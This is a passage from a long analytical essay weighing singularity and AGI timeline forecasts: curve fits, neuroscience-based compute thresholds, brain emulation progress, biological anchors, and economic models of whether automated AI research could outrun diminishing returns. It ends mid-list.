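In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) model AI as a series of overlapping S-curves, one for each wave of research. Their main data are the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They find three waves. In their model, the third wave, deep learning, grows fastest around 2024 and fades between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. The projected total number of systems roughly doubles between 2023 and 2040, and they conclude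 that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

Their model fits the past much better than an exponential does, but the turning point of the third wave falls just after the data end, and the ceiling depends on what happens after that point. Makarenko's logistic went wrong in the same situation. The separate fits for universities, industry and collaborations between them also disagree with the fit for the total. Their growth peaks in 2017, 2022 and 2021 respectively, while growth in the total supposedly peaks in 2024. Growth in a total can't peak later than growth in all of its parts, so either systems from elsewhere make up a good deal of the total or the estimated turning points are off by years.

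In the same comparison, a log-periodic power law, the kind of oscillating curve behind Johansen and Sornette's date of 2052, fits the total almost as well as the multi-wave model. On a standard score that penalises extra constants, where lower is better, the power law gets 168.9 and the multi-wave model 168.6, a difference far too small to choose between them. The multi-wave model fits the university data clearly better, but for AI as a whole, the same 73 years of history are compatible with both a fading wave and a curve built to describe a singularity.

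Even if the turning point is right, it applies to the number of systems, which could grow more slowly while each system improved faster. The time horizons METR measures kept lengthening quickly after 2024. Jin and colleagues also expect a new breakthrough before the current wave runs out, as happened in the previous two waves. It is therefore odd to rule out a singularity by assuming there won't be another breakthrough.

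### One series in five

Choosing what to count can matter even more than choosing the curve. The programmer Cam Pedersen demonstrated this, half as a joke, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026). He took five measures of AI progress and fitted each with a hyperbola that becomes infinite at an unknown date. The measures were:

- scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge
- the amount of text a dollar buys from a model
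- the time between major releases
- the share of code that AI writes, according to figures for the coding assistant Copilot
- the number of research papers on "emergent" behaviour in AI.

When Pedersen fitted all five series together, the best-fitting date was infinitely far away, because a hyperbola with a very distant singularity is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data well. He therefore looked in each series separately for a date that fitted better than both earlier and later ones. Only the count of papers had one, Tuesday 18 July 2034. Removing any of the other four series left this date unchanged, but removing the papers moved it to the edge of the range he was searching. The date also stayed the same to the millisecond when he corrected three MMLU scores after a reader found errors in them.

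Pedersen discloses all this and interprets the result as a singularity in human attention. He concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people react to them faster and faster. The claim about people is plausible, but his data don't support the claim about machines. MMLU scores and the share of code are percentages, so they cannot become infinite, and the share of code had only two data points. He also took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting it, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. At least three of his four "linear" series therefore had little or no chance of showing a singularity even if one was coming.

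The papers were the series most likely to produce a date by accident, since a fashionable word can spread through a research field at an accelerating rate for a few years and then go out of use. Choosing a different series would give a different answer. The forum post *hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits metr* fits a curve of the same general type to METR's time horizons. A forecaster who tries enough series will eventually find one that curves towards a date, so forecasters who use this method need to explain in advance why their chosen series is the one that matters.

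### How well extrapolation has worked

The sceptics mostly chose their examples because they make extrapolation look bad, so the examples don't show how often it fails. Measuring that requires collecting many technologies without knowing how well extrapolation worked for them, then checking the forecasts a simple rule would have made. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) did this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, with cost data for 62 technologies. For each of many past dates, they fitted several rules to the data available by then and compared the predictions with later costs.

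The best rule was Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A plain exponential, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, did nearly as well. The square root of the forecast error, with error measured on a logarithmic scale, rose by about 0.025 for each year ahead. If the error starts at zero, a typical forecast is off by less than a factor of two after twenty years. This record is impressive and hard to reconcile with the view that fitted curves have no predictive value.

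Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how wide a forecast's range should be, and checked the answer against 53 technologies. They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with a trend, so each year brings the average improvement plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. In the simplest version, a forecast τ years ahead based on *m* years of data has an error variance of

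σ²(τ + τ²/*m*),

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from having misjudged the trend, and it grows with the square of the distance, so it dominates long forecasts based on short records.

If computing per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, its recent pace, and a typical yearly shock is 20%, then a twenty-year forecast based on forty years of data has a 95% range that extends a factor of about 9 in either direction, or about five years earlier or later. With only three years of data, the factor is about 130, or twelve years either way. Farmer and Lafond found that a good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind, so the true ranges are wider.

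These results favour long, steady trends like the one in computing prices over short ones like METR's since 2023. They don't support curves that accelerate. Kurzweil's 2001 price formula, which has a shrinking doubling time, overestimated the hardware of late 2025 by a factor of about 600. If he had assumed that the doubling time would stay at its 2000 value of 1.2 years, he would have been wrong by a factor of about 50.

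The technologies tested are also a somewhat favourable sample, since a technology that stalled early is less likely to leave a long record of prices. A cost forecast also needs a threshold before it can date a singularity. A thousandfold error in that threshold would move the date by 17 years, more than three times the five-year error that comes from forty years of price data.

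## What neuroscience supports

Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra all took their thresholds from the brain. Doing so depends on some combination of four assumptions:

- Neurons are simple enough to estimate by counting synapses.
- A detailed scan can become a working model.
- Understanding of the brain grows as fast as computing.
- Once the hardware exists, the software will follow.

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast relied on both scanning the brain and having a theory of how it works. Cotra's model needs neither, so some of the neuroscientists' objections don't apply to it.

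### How much one neuron computes

The inputs to a cortical neuron arrive along a branching tree, where signals on the same branch can amplify one another before they reach the cell body. The neuron therefore does more than add up its inputs and fire when the total is high enough. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) describes training artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, how a detailed computer model of one large cortical neuron responds to many patterns of input. An accurate imitation needed seven layers. The version published in 2021 gives a range of five to eight, and *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, ELSC, puts the network's size at about 600 to 900 artificial units.

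NMDA receptors, which let neighbouring inputs reinforce each other, accounted for most of the complexity. Without them, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron*, concluded that people had probably underestimated animal brains relative to artificial networks. The effect on forecasts could be large. The network that simulated the neuron had millions of parameters. Even one million, each used 1,000 times a second at two operations per use, would require 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, whereas Carlsmith's estimate from synapse counts implies 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron. At 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s each, the brain's 86 billion neurons would require about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If computing per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, that would become affordable about 30 years later than Carlsmith's central figure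 of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Much of that increase comes from imitating the neuron with an unsuitable network. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) matched the same neuron model with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters by building in slowly fading memories. That cuts the delay from 30 years to about 18, and nobody has shown that 10,000 is the minimum. Most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with few inputs, so applying the figure for a large cortical neuron to every neuron overstates the total.

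It is also unclear how much of this ability the brain uses, a question ELSC leaves to future work. An emulation might have to reproduce the ability anyway, but an AI only has to do the brain's tasks. Moravec's method largely avoids the problem because he compared the whole retina with a program that does the same job, however complicated the retina's neurons are. The single-neuron results therefore give good reason to distrust the low end of the synapse counts, but they don't establish a new threshold.

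### From a wiring diagram to a working brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress since Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. It describes the state of research on five animals as follows.

| Animal | Wiring mapped to the synapse | Neurons recorded at once | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete maps | About half | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
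| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Some eye-movement circuits and visual reflexes |
| Fruit fly | Complete adult brains | Tens of thousands | Whole-brain models that predict feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About a million, or 1% | Cortical circuits with inferred wiring |
| Human | 1 mm³ of cortex, under a millionth of the brain | Small local samples | Human-scale test runs with simplified neurons |

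The worm is the most discouraging case. It has only 302 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, but nearly forty years later Zanichelli and colleagues still list a high-fidelity emulation of a small animal as a goal. They scored existing models of all these animals on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all ten.

The main problem is that a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not what the connections do. Electron microscopes reveal little about which chemical a synapse releases, which receptors pick it up or which ion channels a neuron has. These properties determine how strong a connection is and how easily a neuron fires. Models also mostly omit neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Recordings of a living brain could supply some of this missing information, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at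 once, and the physical obstacles to doing so in mammals are severe.

Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding* that researchers might only need to scan the brain's processes in enough detail and reproduce them. But they would still need to know how each part behaves, which they have not learned from the worm's wiring diagram. Results from the fly are more encouraging, since its wiring alone has been enough to predict how some circuits respond. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to learn how structure relates to function in small animals and then apply this to mammals.

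Brain mapping is getting cheaper, but far more slowly than computing. The cost per reconstructed neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The cost per neuron fell 165-fold in about 39 years, halving every 5.3 years on average. If that rate continued, the cost of a human brain map wouldn't fall to a billion dollars until the 2090s, though this is a crude projection from two points. AI has recently cut some of the main tracing errors at least tenfold, so costs could fall much faster, but human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a zebrafish's.

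Memory and data transfer between chips are bigger hardware obstacles than raw processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a simplified mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. One current AI chip can do the arithmetic, but holding the model takes four to seven chips, which must exchange data quickly enough to run it. A forecast based on calculations per dollar leaves out both constraints.

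Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in effort might speed it up a good deal. But Kurzweil expected in 2005 that there would be a usable model of the whole human brain by the mid-2020s, and that step of his timetable has already failed.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that understanding of the brain would come too slowly for Kurzweil's dates. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they held that human-level software has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating one, or from building something equivalent from scratch, and they thought all three unlikely by 2045. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts their argument that duplicating a brain also requires understanding it, just as simulating a bird's flight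 requires more than a complete diagram of its anatomy.

They expected slow progress because of a "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to go further. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their contrast between a computer, which has billions of identical transistors, and a brain, in which evolution has shaped every structure for a particular job.

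The neuroscientist Christof Koch used Moore's law to estimate that it would take about ten million years to work out the interactions among two million neurons in the visual cortex, according to Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*. But engineers understand chips by grouping components into modules, and Koch suggested that the brain might allow the same shortcut. How much the brain's complexity slows efforts to understand it therefore depends on how modular it is.

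The neurobiologist David Linden had made a related objection that July in *The Singularity is Far* (Linden, 2011). He accuses Kurzweil of confusing data with insight, and says that understanding of the brain grows only linearly while data about it grow exponentially. His example is the Allen Brain Atlas, which maps where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain. Researchers find it very useful, but it has produced few "Eureka!" moments. Linden expects neuroscientists to solve the brain's mysteries eventually and disputes only Kurzweil's timetable.

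The data have grown exponentially. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the effective bandwidth of neural recordings rose about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025, doubling every 2.6 years. Insight is harder to measure. Linden gives no unit for it, so the claim that it grows linearly is about as hard to test as Kurzweil's claim of exponential growth. AI Impacts criticizes Allen for the same reason. The worm is probably the best evidence for Linden, because its wiring diagram was complete decades before anyone could do much with it.

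### What the genome limits

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read his book. His main argument against the complexity brake is that the brain's design can't be all that complicated, because it has to fit in the genome:

1. The genome has three billion base pairs, or about 800 million bytes.
2. Much of it is repetitive, so it compresses to about 50 million bytes.
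3. About half of that concerns the brain, leaving 25 million bytes, which Kurzweil equates with a million lines of code.

In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil estimates that describing the connections in an adult brain would take a million times as much information as the genome holds. He explains the difference by saying that the genome specifies processes that begin partly at random and then organise themselves as a person encounters the world. If he is right, Allen is wrong that every structure has its own detailed design, because the genome couldn't hold that much information.

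Myers had already criticized the genome calculation in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (August 2010). He says the genome is data and the program is development, the long process in which cells interact with one another and their surroundings. For example, a brain protein called RHEB is only 184 amino acids long, which Kurzweil's method would compress to about 12 bytes. But biologists had to learn what it does from experiments on the other proteins it works with, because they couldn't have worked it out from its sequence.

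Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome, only to show that its design is simpler than people think. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, answered that the amount of initial information doesn't limit the complexity of what develops from it, just as counting the transistors in an Intel processor doesn't measure the information in the games that run on it. The neurologist Steven Novella took a position closer to Myers's in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He pointed out that the visual cortex needs visual input to develop properly, so no finished brain exists before experience.

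Kurzweil is right that a short set of instructions can produce something very complicated. But this gives little support to his date, because a short design can still take a long time to find. Myers's other objection is harder to answer. Kurzweil never said how much of the brain scientists already understood or how much they still had to learn, and without those two quantities nobody can calculate a date, even if progress is exponential.

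Neither side could be sure how long the obstacles would last. Novella cited speech recognition as a technology in which each improvement was harder than the one before, but trained networks then improved it rapidly. Myers listed protein folding among the unsolved problems, and in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting the structures of single proteins by learning from known examples. Myers was still correct in predicting that nobody by 2020 would be able to compute everything a protein does from its sequence.

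### Moravec's computers arrive

Moravec's hardware forecasts have been largely accurate. The supercomputer Roadrunner reached ten times his estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second for the brain in 2008, two years ahead of his forecast. By the end of 2025, $1,000 bought more than 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations a second, as he had expected for the 2020s. At the current rate, $1,000 will buy that many 32-bit operations a second in about two years.

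Human-level AI software didn't arrive with the hardware. Roadrunner may be weak evidence of this, because it was built mainly for nuclear weapons simulations. IBM's Watson, which was built for AI, ran at about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, close to Moravec's estimate for the whole brain. In 2011 it beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but it couldn't do most of what a child can. A year later, the image-recognition network AlexNet started the deep-learning boom on two consumer graphics cards, which together had about a thirtieth of the computing power Moravec estimated. Its advantages were a better way to use the hardware and a large collection of labelled pictures.

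Moravec also left out the computing needed for training, which Cotra's model includes. At full speed, Roadrunner would have taken over 600 years to do the calculations that Epoch AI estimates went into training GPT-4.

### Yudkowsky on the biological anchors

Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's approach too, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computing so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. The brain also uses about 20 watts of power, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with that much. He also expected AGI to come from methods not yet invented. Cotra estimated how much computing the methods of 2020 would require and reduced that amount at a steady rate, which leaves little room for an invention that suddenly changes the requirement.

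Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended the model in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He thought it was more useful for bounding the date of AGI than for picking a year. He reasoned that if training a brain-sized network by brute force would work, a better method should only make AGI arrive sooner.

Karnofsky's defence answers Yudkowsky's second argument better than his first. A new invention can only help, but the ceiling still depends on brute force working with the amount of computing the anchors suggest, and Yudkowsky denied that connection. The defence also makes the model less informative, because if it provides only a ceiling, someone who expects AGI in 2030 has no reason to change their mind on seeing a median of 2050.

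### What trained systems have shown

By 2025 developers had trained models with enough computing to compare with the lower anchors. The figures for the three models below are estimates.

| Training run or anchor | FLOP |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ |
| A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 years | 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10²⁸ |
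| Cotra's short-horizon anchor | 10³² |

Cotra's anchors assume the methods of 2020, so comparing later models with them requires adjusting for better algorithms. If these halved the compute needed every two and a half years, as she assumed, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 methods. If they halved it every year, the equivalent was 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly more than the lifetime anchor. Models available in summer 2025 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people about three hours. They were far more capable than a quiz machine, but not transformative in Cotra's sense. This is weak evidence against the lifetime anchor, to which she gave only 5% weight, and has little bearing on the anchors thousands of times higher.

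The results are more informative about her horizon lengths. Developers first trained these models mostly to predict the next word, where feedback is immediate, and then trained them on longer tasks. The models became able to do tasks of several hours with far less than the 10³⁷ FLOP of the long-horizon anchor. So at least for work that a program can check, long tasks don't seem to require proportionately long training.

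None of these systems copies a brain in any detail. Artificial networks borrowed the idea of connected units from neuroscience, but their developers didn't need a connectome or an explanation of how people think. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* makes a comparison with flight. People built working aeroplanes without resolving the objections of its imaginary sceptic, who says that birds flap while machines have propellers and fixed wings, and that a diagram of bones, muscles and wing surfaces may be too coarse to explain how a bird flies.

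This makes the brain a much weaker basis for forecasting a date. If the methods that work don't resemble the brain's, they may need far less computing than the brain does, or far more, and researchers can learn which by measuring the AI systems themselves. An error in the estimate of how much computing a neuron does would then matter little. Kurzweil could still be right about 2029, but the reverse-engineered brain models he expected to supply the software would have contributed almost nothing.

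The neuroscientists' objections are weaker for the same reason. Linden and Myers showed that reverse-engineering the brain is much harder than Kurzweil thought, but that isn't evidence of how long it takes to train an AI that works differently. Allen and Greaves did consider AI built from scratch, and thought it was unlikely to improve quickly. METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every seven months or faster since 2019, are strong evidence against that part of their argument, at least for software.

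Their objections still apply in full to mind uploading and to the merging of people with machines that Kurzweil expects by 2045. They would also matter again for AGI if trained networks stopped improving and emulation became the main alternative. The date would then depend mostly on how quickly researchers could map neurons and work out what each connection does, and cheaper chips wouldn't bring it forward much.

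## Whether automated research can outrun diminishing returns

Good's intelligence explosion won't happen if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than machines' ability to find them. Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) gave the first detailed equations for the feedback between machine intelligence and AI research, and assumed that each improvement would be as easy to find as the last. Most of the later dispute is about that assumption.

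### Solomonoff's shrinking intervals

Solomonoff thought that a few thousand creative scientists and engineers were halving the price of computing about every four years. He then supposed that people could buy machines to join them. Let *c* be the size of this community of humans and machines, *x* the computing power a dollar buys, and *R* the yearly spending on machine researchers, with *c* and *x* both starting at 1.

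1. d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*. The community grows each year by as many researchers as the money buys.
2. d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*. Computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Setting *A* to (ln 2)/4 reproduces the four-year halving when *c* is 1.
3. Combining the two gives d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

Because *c* is squared, the community's percentage growth rate eventually rises with its size, and *c* reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive *R*.

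Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion. If the cost kept halving about every four years, it would fall to about 100 million by 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on, a tenth of that cost, makes *R* equal to 0.1 and places the infinity about 11 years later, around 2036. Spending ten times as much would shorten the wait to 4.6 years, and spending a tenth as much would lengthen it to 21.5.

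He didn't believe the infinity would be reached. Infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid, and he expected computing prices to stop falling first. He thought the scientific community would very likely grow a hundredfold before that happened. He was much less sure about the software, since a general theory of problem solving might be anywhere from 1 to 50 years away.

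Yudkowsky gave a simpler version in 1996, which Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years of work in one year, and the two after that in six months. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

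After ten doublings the researchers are 1,024 times as fast, and the four years are up in a day and a half.

This series assumes that research consists entirely of thinking. To a researcher running 1,024 times as fast as a person, an experiment that takes a day would seem to take nearly three years. The series also assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of work. The table shows what happens if each doubling needs more work than the one before.

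| Work needed, compared with previous doubling | Length of each doubling (years) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, … | Infinite after 4 years |
| 1.5 times | 2, 1.5, 1.1, … | Infinite after 8 years |
| Twice | 2, 2, 2, … | Steady exponential growth |
| Three times | 2, 3, 4.5, … | Growth keeps slowing |

The feedback can still produce an explosion as research gets harder, unless the work needed at least doubles each time the researchers' speed doubles.

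### Why the threshold is r = 1

Economists state the same condition in a form they can estimate from data. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the equation

growth rate of *A* = *θA*^(−*β*)*E*^*λ*,

where *A* is the efficiency of software, *E* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *β* measures how quickly discoveries get harder as software improves. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment, and it is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. The returns to research are *r* = *λ*/*β*, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

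If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Each improvement therefore raises the growth rate if *λ* is larger than *β*, so that *r* is above 1, and lowers it if *r* is below 1.

For example, suppose *λ* is 1 and the first doubling takes a year. If *β* is 0.5, *r* is 2, and the doublings take 12 months, 8.5 months, 6 months and so on, so the entire infinite series takes 3.4 years. If *β* is 2, *r* is 0.5, and the doublings take one, two, four, eight years and so on. Software still improves without limit, but the first four doublings take 15 years. Solomonoff's model has *β* = 0, which makes *r* infinite.

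An *r* just above 1 gives a rather slow explosion. At 1.2, all the doublings together take about nine times as long as the first, and at 1.1 about sixteen times as long. Because small differences in *r* change the total this much, current estimates of *r* are too imprecise to help with a date.

### Estimates for software

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers test every proposed change and record how much it strengthens the program. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and used the number of tests as a measure of research effort. It estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 1.12, which includes the threshold.

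Epoch AI's median estimates of the returns to research effort were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. Each estimate compares a single average growth rate with the number of people publishing in the field. The vision data measure how efficiently a model can be trained, and the reinforcement-learning data measure how much practice a model needs. Neither measures how many more AI researchers could run on the same chips.

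For AI software as a whole, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6 in their 2025 paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They judged it about 60% likely that an explosion would produce more than three years of progress in one year. Such a wide range is partly a matter of judgement, and most of it lies above the threshold only because its upper end is so high.

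A shortcut for estimating *r* is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. This works when progress is steady, because the extra effort then just offsets the extra difficulty. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, which gives an *r* of 1. But the published estimates they list for AI software range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold improvement a year. With effort still tripling, the lowest gives an *r* of 0.37 and the highest 2.1. Part of that spread is because some estimates cover only the first stage of training and others cover everything. Still, researchers would need to agree on how fast AI software has been improving before they could use this method to tell whether *r* is above or below the threshold.

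### Whether a shortage of experiments stops the loop

To make discoveries, AI companies need researchers and the computing power to test their ideas. In a software-only intelligence explosion, the number of automated researchers grows rapidly while computing power stays fixed.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill attempt to correct for this in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They estimate yearly growth, in logarithmic terms, at 1.3 for research computing, 0.85 for research staff, and 1.1 for software efficiency. Giving computing two-thirds of the weight makes total effort grow at 1.15, and dividing efficiency growth by this gives an *r* of about 0.96. This value applies if staff and computing grow together. If only the number of researchers grows, only the remaining third of the weight counts, and the effective *r* falls to about 0.32.

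That calculation assumes a fixed weight for computing. Whether the true effect is milder or much worse depends on how well researchers can substitute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, represent research effort as

*F* = (*γK*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)),

where *K* is research computing, *L* is intellectual labour and *γ* is the weight on computing. The crucial number is *σ*, the elasticity of substitution. Suppose that the weights are equal and that both inputs start at 1.

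| *σ* | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 30 | Unlimited |

When *σ* is below 1, even infinitely many researchers soon run out of useful things to do. An explosion could then happen only if discoveries got easier as software improved, but in that case a fixed staff of human researchers could also produce one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. When *σ* is above 1, an explosion requires the usual condition that *r* exceeds 1.

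Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between computing and salaries from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If firms respond by shifting strongly towards computing, the two inputs are good substitutes. The 27 observations gave a *σ* of 2.58, well above 1.

But experiments need more computing power as the leading models grow, if testing an idea requires a model of nearly the same size. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, the same 27 observations gave an estimate of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

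The second version is closer to how AI companies describe their work, and the first has better data, but neither deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every firm always used a third as much for research as for training. The results would stand if the true ratio was different but constant, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because the assumption determines the number of experiments that this estimate is supposed to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments.

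Faster machine researchers might get around a shortage of computing power by designing better experiments, or by learning from small models what used to require large ones. But some of the best algorithms improve large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the computing power available for training, however clever the researchers are. Randomly giving research teams different amounts of computing power would help settle the question, but only AI companies can run that experiment at the relevant scale.

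People could also be the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes improvements that let the same chips do more research from those that shrink the share of tasks only people can do. Because research tasks complement one another, a company with AI programmers could still have to wait for a person to choose the next project. The model leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, so meeting its conditions for an intelligence explosion wouldn't guarantee one.

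All of this concerns software improving on a fixed stock of chips. If better AI also earns revenue that buys more chips, an explosion can happen with an *r* below 1. Epoch AI considers this combined route more likely to lead to accelerating growth than software alone. It is also slower, because companies have to build the chips and power stations.

### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

In their 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and three other economists measured research productivity by dividing the growth of various technologies by the number of researchers working on them. By 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

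Falling research productivity shows only that *β* is above zero, which doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, though people often cite these results against one. Chip density doubled about 20 times over that period while research effort doubled about four times, which makes *r* roughly 5, far above the threshold. For the whole economy, the same paper implies an *r* of about 0.32, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when repeating the calculation. The evidence for diminishing returns is very strong, but whether they diminish fast enough to prevent an intelligence explosion depends on the technology. Software seems to lie somewhere between chips and the economy as a whole.

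The physicist Jonathan Huebner argued in 2005 that innovation had been declining for over a century. He divided a historical list of important innovations by world population and found that the rate peaked in 1873. His second measure, American patents per head, peaked in 1915. Dividing by world population exaggerates the decline, because population grew fastest in places where few people had the chance to do research. Historians also take time to recognise which recent inventions matter. The futurist John Smart replied that a growing share of innovation happens inside machines and companies, where list-makers don't see it. Patents per head later rose above the 1915 level, but patent law and business habits changed so much in between that this proves little either way. Even if Huebner's decline were real, it would be another sign that *β* is positive, but it wouldn't show that *r* is below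 1.

William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize for economics in 2018, reasoned in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that an economy approaching a singularity should show certain trends, and he tested for them in American data.

| What should happen | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It didn't |
| Wages grow faster | They didn't |
| Capital accumulates ever faster relative to output | It didn't |
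| Consumers spend a growing share on information goods as prices fall | They didn't |
| A growing share of income goes to owners of capital | It did, slowly |
| Computers and software become a growing share of capital | They did, slowly |

At the pace he measured, the last two trends would take about a century to reach the levels his theory requires. The results are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way when he collected the data, before large language models were in wide use. They are weaker evidence about the date of a future one, because if AI companies automated their own research, the effects would appear in their laboratories well before national wages.

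The computer scientist Toby Walsh and the philosopher David Thorstad make more general arguments. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Walsh points out that thinking faster isn't the same as thinking better, since a dog that thought a thousand times as fast still wouldn't play chess. He adds that a system could get better at many tasks without getting better at improving itself, and that some problems get harder so quickly that exponentially faster computers barely help. These points show that an intelligence explosion isn't inevitable, but Walsh would need evidence that AI research is the kind of problem he describes to show that one is unlikely.

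Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, argues that a claim of such rapid growth needs very strong evidence, and that its supporters haven't supplied it. He notes that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess and weather forecasting. But this pattern depends on the scale used to measure performance. A linear gain in chess rating means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by multiplying the effect of software on capability by the effect of capability on research, so that the unit of capability cancels out. Thorstad's demand for better evidence is more persuasive. Forethought's own range for *r* spans a factor of nine, so nobody can justifiably treat an explosion as the default outcome.

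### Whether the loop has started

Each year's AI models help to some extent to build the next year's, but that alone isn't an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which progress would speed up even if staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. This is hard to observe because those inputs are still growing. Staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. METR found that Anthropic's internal capability score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but extra money and chips could account for some of that.

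Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate the strength of the loop by multiplying three numbers, whose product must exceed 1:

1. The returns to research, which they take to be 1.
2. The proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. The number of points gained when software efficiency rises by a given proportion, about 6.5 for each unit on a natural logarithmic scale.

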